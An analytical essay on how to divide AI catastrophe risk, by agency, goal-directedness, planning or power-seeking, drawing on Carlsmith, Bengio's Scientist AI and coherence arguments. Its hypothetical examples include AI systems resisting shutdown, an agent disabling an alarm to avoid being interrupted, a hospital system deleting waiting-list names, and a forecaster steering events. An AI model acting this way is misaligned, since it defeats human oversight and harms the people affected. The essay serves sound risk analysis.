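# Dividing AI risk by agency, goal-directedness, planning and power-seeking: which divisions hold up

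## What it means to divide a risk into parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in many ways. Someone could use it to design a weapon, a faulty system could shut down something millions of people depend on, or a capable system could pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. Researchers often separate the dangers that come from machines pursuing goals from the rest, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Some draw it at agency, which loosely means the capacity to pursue objectives by acting on a model of the world. Others draw it at goal-directedness, planning, power-seeking, or whether something is working against the safeguards. Still others think the line should not depend on any property of the AI system.

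All of these proposals address whether an AI catastrophe would happen because a machine pursued a goal, and whether that question can be answered. The answer affects how to allocate money and effort. Research on what AI systems aim at covers most of the danger if most of it comes from goals. But if goals account for only a small part, that research could succeed completely and leave the world nearly as exposed as before.

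Most of the catastrophes in question are existential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and a permanent, unintended loss of human control over the future very probably would too.

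The question of an AI system's goals arises because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and an algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Training selects for behaviour and does not determine what the system ends up aiming at, if it aims at anything. Carlsmith describes current machine learning as a search for systems that score well on some measurable standard, but whose objectives the developers neither directly control nor understand.

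A language model, a program that has learned to predict text, illustrates the difficulty. In its plain form, it takes a question and returns an answer. To run it as an agent, a developer gives it an objective and some tools, such as a web browser, then carries out the actions it writes, feeds the results back in, and repeats. It is debatable whether this makes the model an agent in any deeper sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans. Its own definition requires, among other things, that a system can generate actions towards a given objective and represent how actions relate to outcomes.

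Misalignment is unintended behaviour caused by what a system aims at or what its training favoured, rather than by a lack of information or skill. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system.

### Adding and multiplying

Analysts break up a risk in two ways that are easy to confuse. A division sorts the possible catastrophes into groups that don't overlap, so the groups' probabilities add up to the total. A chain follows one route to catastrophe through successive steps, and the probability of the whole route is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Both are part of ordinary risk analysis. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes splitting a problem into scenarios and using conditional probability to find the likelihood of a scenario made up of several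 events.

Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070 and concerns highly capable systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand how power would help them. It is a series of premises, and he gave each one a rough credence, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
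| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
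| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This gives his figure of about 5%, which he did not treat as firm. In the original report, his low-end and high-end credences gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith lists several weaknesses of using a chain of premises. People may fail to update properly on the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. They may also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so that every extra premise lowers the product. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. As a check, he tried a three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one of several reviews the report received, makes the more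 basic objection that the breakdown may bias readers towards low estimates. It relates this to an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the risk may be more naturally disjunctive. On that view, things can go wrong in many ways, and a single list of conditions that must all hold doesn't fit the problem.

The other 95% is the chance that at least one of Carlsmith's six premises fails, which is different from the chance that things go well. If we sort futures by the first premise to fail, his numbers give shares of 35%, 13%, 31.2%, 7.3%, 8.1% and 0.3%, with the last 5.1% going to futures where no premise fails. This is a proper division that adds up to 100%, but it sorts futures only by whether the premises of one argument hold. A future in which nobody builds the relevant systems can still contain an engineered plague. Carlsmith says that his product is a lower bound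 even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some of those could happen without all six premises being true. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, and those in which misaligned systems do damage without seeking power.

Divisions go wrong differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 10% and the chance of one through a runaway agent at 6%. Adding them gives 16%. Now suppose that 3% of the probability lies in cases of both kinds, where a group releases an agent on purpose and the agent then goes far beyond anything the group wanted. Those cases are in both figures, and the correct total is

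P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 6% − 3% = 13%.

The 13% consists of 7% misuse alone, 3% runaway agent alone and 3% both. An analyst who wants the figures to add up to the total has to decide where to count the shared cases or give them their own category.

That decision affects how alarming each group looks. If the analyst files the shared cases under misuse, the runaway-agent figure falls from 6% to 3%, but the total risk does not change. A comment under the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition of "existential risk from misaligned AI" lowers the estimate by moving cases into AI risk in general, which may give readers a false sense of security unless the wider figure appears beside it.

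### Six tests

A division of AI risk is sound, in the sense used from here on, if it passes six tests.

1. It rests on one principle.
2. No case falls on both sides.
3. No case is left out.
4. There is a fact about which side a case falls on.
5. The verdict stays the same when someone redraws the boundary of "the system".
6. The sides differ in how likely they are, in how events would unfold, or in what would prevent them.

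The requirements of a single principle, no overlap and full coverage come from traditional logic. Frické (2016), in *Logical division*, takes them from a 1918 textbook and explains why a division needs a single principle. An old library scheme, for example, sorted the people who receive education into teenagers, adults, older persons, parents and housewives. It mixed age with family position and occupation, so one person could belong to several groups. Stock (1888), in *Deductive Logic*, considers overlap the best test of whether a division is sound, because overlap shows that the division mixes two principles. He adds that groups can be mutually exclusive and still rest on mixed principles.

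Lists of AI catastrophes are prone to the same fault. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers in AI safety and governance to spread their probability over five scenarios and a remainder, and 75 of them replied. The scenarios were a fast takeover by a single hostile system, many systems that training had accidentally made influence-seeking, systems pursuing easily measured goals in place of what people care about, war, and misuse. The first three are defined by what the AI systems pursue, and the last two by what people do. A war can include misuse, so the misuse option excluded certain wars, but the paper still acknowledges limitations in how well the scenarios exclude one another. The remainder, "other scenarios", ensures that the list leaves nothing out, but it has no description and received the highest median probability, 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each named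 scenario.

A simple way to pass the tests on overlap and coverage is to choose a property and ask whether each case has it. Frické observes that if one group is defined as the negation of the other, the two cannot share members or leave any out. Stock derives the same result from the law of excluded middle, the principle that a statement or its negation must be true, but he cautions that logic alone does not guarantee that either group has any members. "Goal-directed or not" therefore covers every possible AI catastrophe without overlap, even if every case turns out to be on one side.

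This all assumes that the property is definite. If "goal-directed" is like "tall", with borderline cases that nothing settles, the guarantee fails for those cases. A critic of a has-it-or-lacks-it division gains little by looking for other scenarios it missed, so the serious disputes are about the remaining tests.

The demand for a fact is weaker than a demand that anyone can currently discover it; Carlsmith, for one, explicitly does not assume that it will be easy to tell whether a given system is planning. The worry is that there may be no fact to find. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging any of the four. For example, even a broken thermostat that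 always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and some further principle is needed to rule that goal out as meaningless. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and no longer an objective feature of a system. That is a fair description of what the view implies, but it does not show that the view is false.

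The boundary test is separate because a property can be definite once the boundary is fixed and still change when the boundary moves. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some purposes the stick is part of the person feeling their way with it, and for others it is part of the surroundings. The same choice arises with AI. Suppose a language model writes a list of steps, a script executes them, and an employee approves the expensive ones. If the analyst draws the boundary around the model alone, the system is a program that turns text into text. If the boundary also includes the script, the system pursues an objective in the world. If it includes the whole office, the system is the company, which was an agent all along. Carlsmith allows that a planning system can consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans in this way by itself, so on his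 account too, whether a system counts as planning can depend on how much the analyst includes. A defender of the division can fix the boundary in advance, but then has to justify that choice.

A division can have definite sides and a stable boundary and still be useless, as it would be if we sorted AI catastrophes by the day of the week they began. The last test is whether anything follows from knowing which side a risk falls on, and the difference that matters most is probably a difference in remedy. The survey's category included risks with different remedies. It counted as "due to AI" any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Its authors confirmed that they meant to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built it in time. A commenter objected that this grouped catastrophes from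 too much AI with catastrophes from too little, although one might call for shutting research down and the other for funding it. The authors replied that they were asking what might go wrong, not what to do about it. That is reasonable for a survey, but someone choosing between policies needs to separate the two kinds of catastrophe.

Groups defined by what they lack do especially badly on this test. Frické quotes the nineteenth-century logician Stanley Jevons on the awkwardness of dividing the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex. "Non-agentic AI risk" is a similar group, since it may include bioterrorism, a failure of automated infrastructure and a war that nobody wanted, which have no remedy in common. A division can still be useful if the positive group is coherent and needs its own precautions, but it should not imply that the remaining risks also form a coherent group.

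More than one way of dividing a risk may be valid. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, note that different methods of listing scenarios can produce different lists for the same problem. They propose treating each list as an approximation to a true set of scenarios that does not depend on the method. If they are right, two analysts who divide AI risk differently need not contradict each other, but their estimates of the total risk should agree.

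### Systems, behaviours and routes

People who divide AI risk may be sorting different kinds of things. Some sort systems, for example into agents and tools. Others sort behaviours, since a system that can plan does not plan everything it does, just as a person who can organise a journey also pulls a hand off a hot stove without thinking. Others might sort causal routes, meaning the whole sequences of events that end in catastrophe. Only the routes have probabilities that add up to the risk of catastrophe. One route may involve a dozen systems, some of them agents, so sorting the systems does not determine how to classify the route.

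This is why it matters whether a catastrophe merely involves an agent or happens because of its agency. An AI agent that runs a regional power grid might misread a faulty sensor and cut the supply in midwinter. A fixed control program with the same sensor would have done the same, so the agent's pursuit of a goal doesn't explain the disaster. But if the agent switches off an alarm because the alarm would bring in engineers who would interrupt its task, the goal does explain the act, and replacing the sensor would not help. Some cases fall between these two. An agent might work its way round several obstacles to reach a control it should never have touched, and then make an ordinary mistake with it. Its persistence explains how it reached the control but not the mistake. Many real cases may well be of this mixed kind, and a division by causes needs a rule for them.

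Carlsmith builds the stricter reading into his premises, where systems seek power "because of problems with their objectives". An agent that did a trillion dollars of damage through a miscalculation would not satisfy them. Misuse needs an equally careful definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses the term more broadly than most, for existential risks that arise from human decisions and actions and not from autonomous AI. It contrasts these with accidents, such as a takeover by a misaligned system. But somebody also decided to build and deploy that system, so if involving a human decision were enough, every AI catastrophe would count as misuse.

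Another problem with dividing risk by whether an agent was merely involved is that the results change with how companies run their software. If companies ran nearly all their AI systems as agents, nearly every AI catastrophe would involve an agent, including those caused by sensor failures. The agentic share of the risk would then approach 100%, even if the pursuit of goals had become no more dangerous.

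## Dividing by agency: agents against tools

The most familiar way to divide AI risk separates agents from tools. A tool, such as a route planner or a protein-folding predictor, gives an answer and leaves someone else to decide what to do with it. An agent takes its own steps towards an objective. People who draw this line are usually concerned about a takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and disempower humanity. They argue that only agents could cause one, so developers could get much of the value of advanced AI from powerful tools without that risk.

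A grid with two axes, breadth of knowledge and agency, lays out the reasoning.

| | Narrow knowledge | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not agentic | A protein-folding program | A language model that only predicts text |
| Agentic | A program that plays Go | A system that pursues goals in the wider world |

Go programs have beaten the best human players for years, but they can only affect the position on a board. A text predictor has absorbed a large share of what people have written, but in its plain form it doesn't work towards any particular state of the world. On this argument, a takeover could come only from the bottom right cell. Large language models made the argument more plausible because they showed that a system can become very knowledgeable without anyone giving it goals. The argument doesn't cover misuse, since a person could still ask a tool to design a virus.

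### A scientist that does not act

A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a detailed plan for a powerful tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. They break agency into three parts:

- intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge;
- affordances, the actions open to a system;
- goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.

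A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, is intelligent but has no affordances, or ways to act on the world. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. By this definition, a plain text predictor has no goals, though further training on human approval typically gives it some.

Scientist AI is based on the claim that a system needs all three parts to pose the dangers described, so removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to output a probability, and its training would give it no preference among outcomes. The design restricts two parts instead of one for redundancy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the plan as an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

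Scientist AI would have two components. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and give more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories by weight. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. If one theory has a weight of 70% and puts the chance of damage at 10%, and another has a weight of 30% and puts it at 60%, the output is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. The doctor then decides whether to prescribe the drug. The system would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

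People write with motives, and a system that imitates their writing may pick those motives up. The training data would therefore record who said what and leave the truth of each statement as a separate unknown. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data would record that Company X said on a particular date that its product is safe, and the system would have to work out separately whether that is true.

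A designer can leave goals out of a system and still find that training has put some in. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond with a rule for training: developers must never reward or select a version of the system because of what happened after people used its answers. They then argue that a dangerous version is unlikely to appear by accident. To bring about a harm that is hard to achieve, it would have to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and few possible versions do that. Their theorem has the form

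P(training produces a dangerous version) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous versions found at any given level of training error, and C is how far training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not supply the real values. The authors argue that both are small, and the reassurance is only as good as those arguments. They also exclude misuse, honest mistakes and any agents that people build on top of the system.

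### Agency in degrees

Bengio and his co-authors accept that agency comes in degrees, and other researchers have built whole accounts on this. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
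- directness of impact: its actions take effect without a human in between;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the rest, and the user would no longer control which papers it treated as relevant.

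In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on a different set of four properties: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They propose a scale for each. The autonomy scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and starts with a system that can act only as its user dictates. Instead of deciding whether a system counts as an agent, they profile it on all four scales, as they do for the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools.

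These accounts differ from each other and from the grid. In the grid, generality is a separate axis from agency, so AlphaGo is fully an agent, though a narrow one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as part of agency, so AlphaGo's narrowness makes it less of an agent. They also treat autonomy as central to every definition they reviewed, whereas Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making.

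If agency has several dimensions, a yes-or-no division into agents and tools hides what makes a given system dangerous. A system that drafts a ten-year strategy for managers to carry out plans further ahead than a trading program that places thousands of orders a minute by a simple rule, but the trading program acts more directly. Neither is more agentic overall unless someone decides how much each dimension counts. They also need different precautions, because managers can scrutinise a strategy before acting on it, but nobody can check thousands of orders a minute.

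The share of risk attributed to agents also depends on where the analyst puts the cut-off between agents and tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 10%, of which 2 points come from systems with little agency, 5 from systems with a moderate amount and 3 from systems with a lot. An analyst who counts only the last group as agents will report that agents account for 30% of the risk. An analyst who also counts the middle group will report 80%, even if the two agree about every system.

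Defenders of the line can reasonably reply that if the danger requires several ingredients together, developers can remove one completely, leaving no cut-off to argue about. That is why Bengio and colleagues aim to eliminate goal-directedness, not just reduce it. Their case depends on whether training can remove it entirely and whether users will then keep it out.

Researchers still disagree about which characteristics make a system an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted and uses the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found definitions still unsettled. They quote Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which offers a working definition but says there is no consensus.

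Two other papers from 2026 show how much definitions of agency differ. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough. An agent's actions must also follow rationally from its beliefs and desires, and an observer must be able to explain them that way. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also consider goal-directedness too weak a test, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all settle into stable or recurring behaviour. They mainly defend an account drawn from biology, in which agency begins when a self-maintaining organisation can also anticipate what may happen and adjust how it deals with its environment.

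A company might run a language model in a loop to negotiate with suppliers. The system would score fairly high on the characteristics that Chan and colleagues list. It may do badly on the test that Wilson and colleagues propose if nobody can trace its offers to anything like beliefs and desires, although an agent is more worrying when nobody can explain it. It would probably fall short of the biological standard too, because it does not build or repair itself. Whichever definition is used, it could bankrupt a supplier. The stricter definitions may suit the questions they were written for, but a division of risk needs a definition that reflects danger, and the looser one from Chan and colleagues does this better. Anyone who reports an "agentic" share of the risk should at least say which definition they used.

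### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An AI system that only makes forecasts sometimes changes the outcomes it predicts, because people act on its forecasts. Researchers call this performative prediction. It can happen even though such a system seems as far from an agent as a useful AI system can be.

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it publishes 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Either forecast would be accurate, so telling the system to be accurate does not determine which one it will publish.

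The way developers train the system might favor forecasts that cause the failures they predict. A common measure of error is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. When a forecast p matches the true chance of failure, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. If developers compare versions of the system by their scores after publication and keep the best, they will tend to keep the version that causes bank runs, because whether a bank will fail is easier to predict during a run than in a calm month.

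Scores of this kind can also reward inaccuracy. Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting probability, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% is overconfident, because it raises the probability to only 90%, but its expected squared error is 0.10. Training on the score therefore favours the forecast of 100%.

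In both examples the system steers events, although nobody gave it any aim beyond keeping its error low. Whether this counts as agency depends on the account of agency. Chan and colleagues mention that even simple predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, can shift users' interests instead of predicting better, and they treat this as an increase in agency. Bengio and his co-authors would say that such training creates a hidden aim, and they rule it out.

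Bengio and colleagues have offered two ways to handle the remaining problem. In 2025, they suggested asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody ever sees the answer. A second copy of the system would then estimate whether releasing the answer could do harm. This removes the opportunity to manipulate people through the forecast, but the forecast may stop being true once people read it. In the 2026 paper, they instead have the system work out what would happen under each forecast it might publish, and they never use the results to train it. If several forecasts would come true, the software around the system chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

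This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden aims. But the surrounding software and the people who wrote its criteria must now choose between the calm month and the bank run. If they choose badly, the forecaster on its own is a tool that answered correctly, while the forecaster together with its software selected the outcome. The verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and in a sound division it should not.

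### Agents built from tools

Planning and acting can also take place in separate systems. A planning oracle would take a goal and a description of the situation and return the best next step, and a passive actor would do whatever the oracle recommends. Companies already work a little like this, in that the board decides and the company, which has no mind of its own, signs the contract. With AI, a user could supply the goal and have a script carry out the oracle's recommendations, in the same kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent.

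Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. The system keeps no memory between questions, but each question can include a record of everything that has happened so far. The user's text supplies the goal, the oracle supplies the intelligence and the script supplies the affordances, so together they have all three parts of agency.

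They also warn that asking for plans can bring back some of the dangers of agents. Searching for plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, even if no reward exists. The main protection they propose is another copy of Scientist AI that estimates the harm from each question or answer and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This copy would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international coordination.

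The arrangement may still be safer than a single agent with its own goals. If the oracle has no goals, the danger comes mainly from the goal the user writes, and the user can stop asking questions at any time. An agent with its own goals might have a reason to prevent the user from stopping. Splitting an agent into parts therefore changes what could go wrong and how to stop it, even though the assembled system is still an agent.

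People can also supply the planning. An intelligence agency might have an AI system that is extraordinarily good at breaking into computer networks and writing persuasive messages but cannot plan a campaign. Officers would choose the targets, decide when to wait and work out how to avoid detection, and the system would carry out each task. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, similarly relied on people for strategy. If the agency's officers wanted to seize power permanently, they might disempower everyone else as thoroughly as a rogue machine could.

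Even if the officers and their system together form an agent, so that this catastrophe came from agency, it matters in practice that the officers do the planning. Laws and access controls can apply to them. They have to communicate and move resources, which leaves traces that investigators can find. They can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that machines planning for themselves would not have.

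This reply is right about prevention, but it gives up the original division between agents and tools. If the pair is an agent, then both catastrophes involve agency, and they differ in whether people or software did the planning. That difference can fade as officers go from writing every step to choosing between plans that the system suggests, and then to approving whatever it recommends. It is hard to say when the plan stops being theirs. Someone who believes only that a machine takeover requires an agentic machine can accept all of this and call the case misuse. But the case does count against the conclusion that a world with only tools would be safe.

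### Why tools turn into agents

The line between agents and tools would be even less useful if tools tended to become agents. When a system only gives advice, a person has to check the advice, choose and act, and a customer who can skip those steps saves time and wages. Agents may also think better, because they can decide what to look up, test a draft and try again when it fails. If this argument is right, developers will keep turning tools into agents.

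Bengio and his co-authors largely agree that there is pressure to build agents. They think competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more agentic systems, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars. But they disagree that this outcome is inevitable. They think scientific research can get much of what it needs from a system that proposes explanations and experiments, while people carry out the experiments.

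So far developers have mostly done what the argument predicts, and companies now routinely run language models as agents. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Those figures probably cover a wide range of systems, because people use the word "agent" loosely, and some of those systems might rate low on the characteristics that Chan and colleagues list.

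A language model used to be the standard example of a system with general knowledge and no agency. Now the same model can answer a question in a chat window and, a few minutes later, run in a loop with access to a company's files. Its place in the grid depends on how people use it, so an analyst has to classify each use of a model instead of the model itself.

We don't yet know whether a tool could compete with these agents. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI gives requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data, but no finished algorithm. The designers of Scientist AI also expected other people to keep building agents, which is one reason they want it to serve as a guardrail for those agents. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the non-agentic system estimates the likely benefits and harms before the patch goes out.

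Suppose the tool's estimate of harm is far too low, and the patch shuts down the computers of every hospital in a country. The agent proposed the patch to complete its task, and the tool's mistake let it through, so the disaster counts as both an agent risk and a tool risk.

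## Dividing by goal-directedness

We could instead divide AI risks by goal-directedness, which is how far a system's behaviour works to bring about a particular outcome. For the hospital disaster, it may be better to ask whether either system was working towards an outcome that the shutdown served than whether an agent or a tool caused it. If neither system was, the disaster was an accident, whichever of them we call an agent.

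The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls the reasoning behind this line the Misspecified Goal argument. On this argument, a very intelligent AI system will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against us. Suppose a hospital's AI system aims to shorten the waiting list. It could help doctors treat people faster, but it could also delete names from the list, and then it would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring them.

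Shah accepts this argument for systems that have goals. It gives no reason to fear a system without goals, so the risk depends on whether a system has them. He doubts that intelligence alone guarantees that it will. People may assume it does because "it is pursuing a goal" is their default explanation for anything that does something impressive.

Shah illustrates the difference with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that works out its moves still plays perfectly, but the one with the table starts losing to almost anybody. Shah therefore looks for a goal that lets us predict what a system will do in new situations by asking what would best achieve that goal. Human well-being could be such a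 goal, unlike "take actions whose names begin with A", though he admits that he has no theory to separate the two.

### Trying to derive goals from rationality

Some people have tried to show that any sufficiently intelligent system will have goals because it will be rational. They start from expected utility theory, a theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If a sunny picnic is worth 10 to someone, a rainy one 0 and a trip to the cinema 6, they should choose the picnic when the chance of sun is above 60%.

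Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent choosing in any other way will lose things it values. The standard example is a money pump. In the version from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and $10, and a trader charges $1 for each swap.

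| Swap | Fruit afterwards | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Apple | $10 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | $9 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | $8 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | $7 |

The agent wanted every swap, but it now has the same apple and $3 less. No set of utilities fits its preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's. Coherent preferences, which satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, contain no such cycles.

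The argument for danger starts from the claim that a superintelligent system would not waste money in ways humans could spot, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. A maximiser has a reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. The conclusion is that a superintelligent system would be dangerous, and it requires no assumption about what the system wants.

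*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. It reviews the theorems that people usually cite for this claim and finds that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't show that an agent who violates those axioms will lose anything.

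One of those axioms requires an agent to prefer one option in every pair or rank the two as equal. An agent might have no ranking between a job in music and a job in law, even if one of them came with an extra dollar. It could then swap the music job plus a dollar for the law job, swap the law job for the music job alone, and end up a dollar worse off. But it can violate the axiom and still avoid this loss by refusing any option it considers worse than one it has already given up.

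### The twitching robot

Shah's objection applies even to an agent that is perfectly coherent. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he argues that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that the function can score whole histories of the world. Take a robot that only twitches, and define

U(history) = 1 if the history is the one that actually occurs, and 0 for every other history.

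If the robot jerks left or right at three moments, it has eight possible sequences. If it goes left, right, right, we can give that sequence a score of 1 and the other seven a score of 0, so the robot could not have done better. If chance also affects what happens, we can give a 1 to every history in which the robot's movements match its program, and it again could not have done better.

The fruit swapper also passes if we suppose that it wanted to make those three swaps and pay $3. People can have similar preferences. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that people pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home because they want the trip, not because the airline has tricked them.

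This doesn't mean that the robot wants to twitch. If it broke down tomorrow, the function would give a 1 to the history in which it broke down. A robot that aimed to twitch as often as possible would be a worry, because it would have a reason to secure electricity and spare parts. Both robots are coherent, so we can't judge from a system's coherence alone whether to worry about it.

We could rule out the twitching robot by assuming that AI systems have preferences about how the world turns out rather than about exact histories. Shah would accept that this changes the conclusion, but the assumption doesn't follow from rationality. The best support for it probably comes from training. If developers reward a delivery robot for parcels that arrive, a version that carries the same parcel back and forth will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. Developers now train language models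 partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, which favours systems that steer towards outcomes.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, makes a related case for expecting goal-directed behaviour to come from the abilities that hard tasks such as original science require, together with the imprecision of training. This seems a much better basis than the theorems, but it is a claim about how people build AI and could be true of only some systems.

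### A pressure instead of a proof

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, thinks that coherence arguments still tell us something about how advanced AI will behave. She objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, when we need to know what is likely. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. For example, two couples might sit in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably decide and drive off.

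In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could explain this by saying that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it cares about the user's money and weighs it inconsistently, both the program and the people who made it have a reason to change how it behaves.

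Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. A system that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to prefer one exact sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it will waste less effort working against itself, the way a company wastes effort when it goes through three chief executives with different strategies.

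She doesn't claim that this pressure is strong. According to the AI Impacts page, a system would reform itself only if it noticed the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to care, treated the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences. A system wouldn't necessarily treat the loss as a reason to change, since the fruit swapper wanted each of the swaps that cost it a dollar. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, although software could change much faster.

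A system's attempt to make its preferences consistent can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before.

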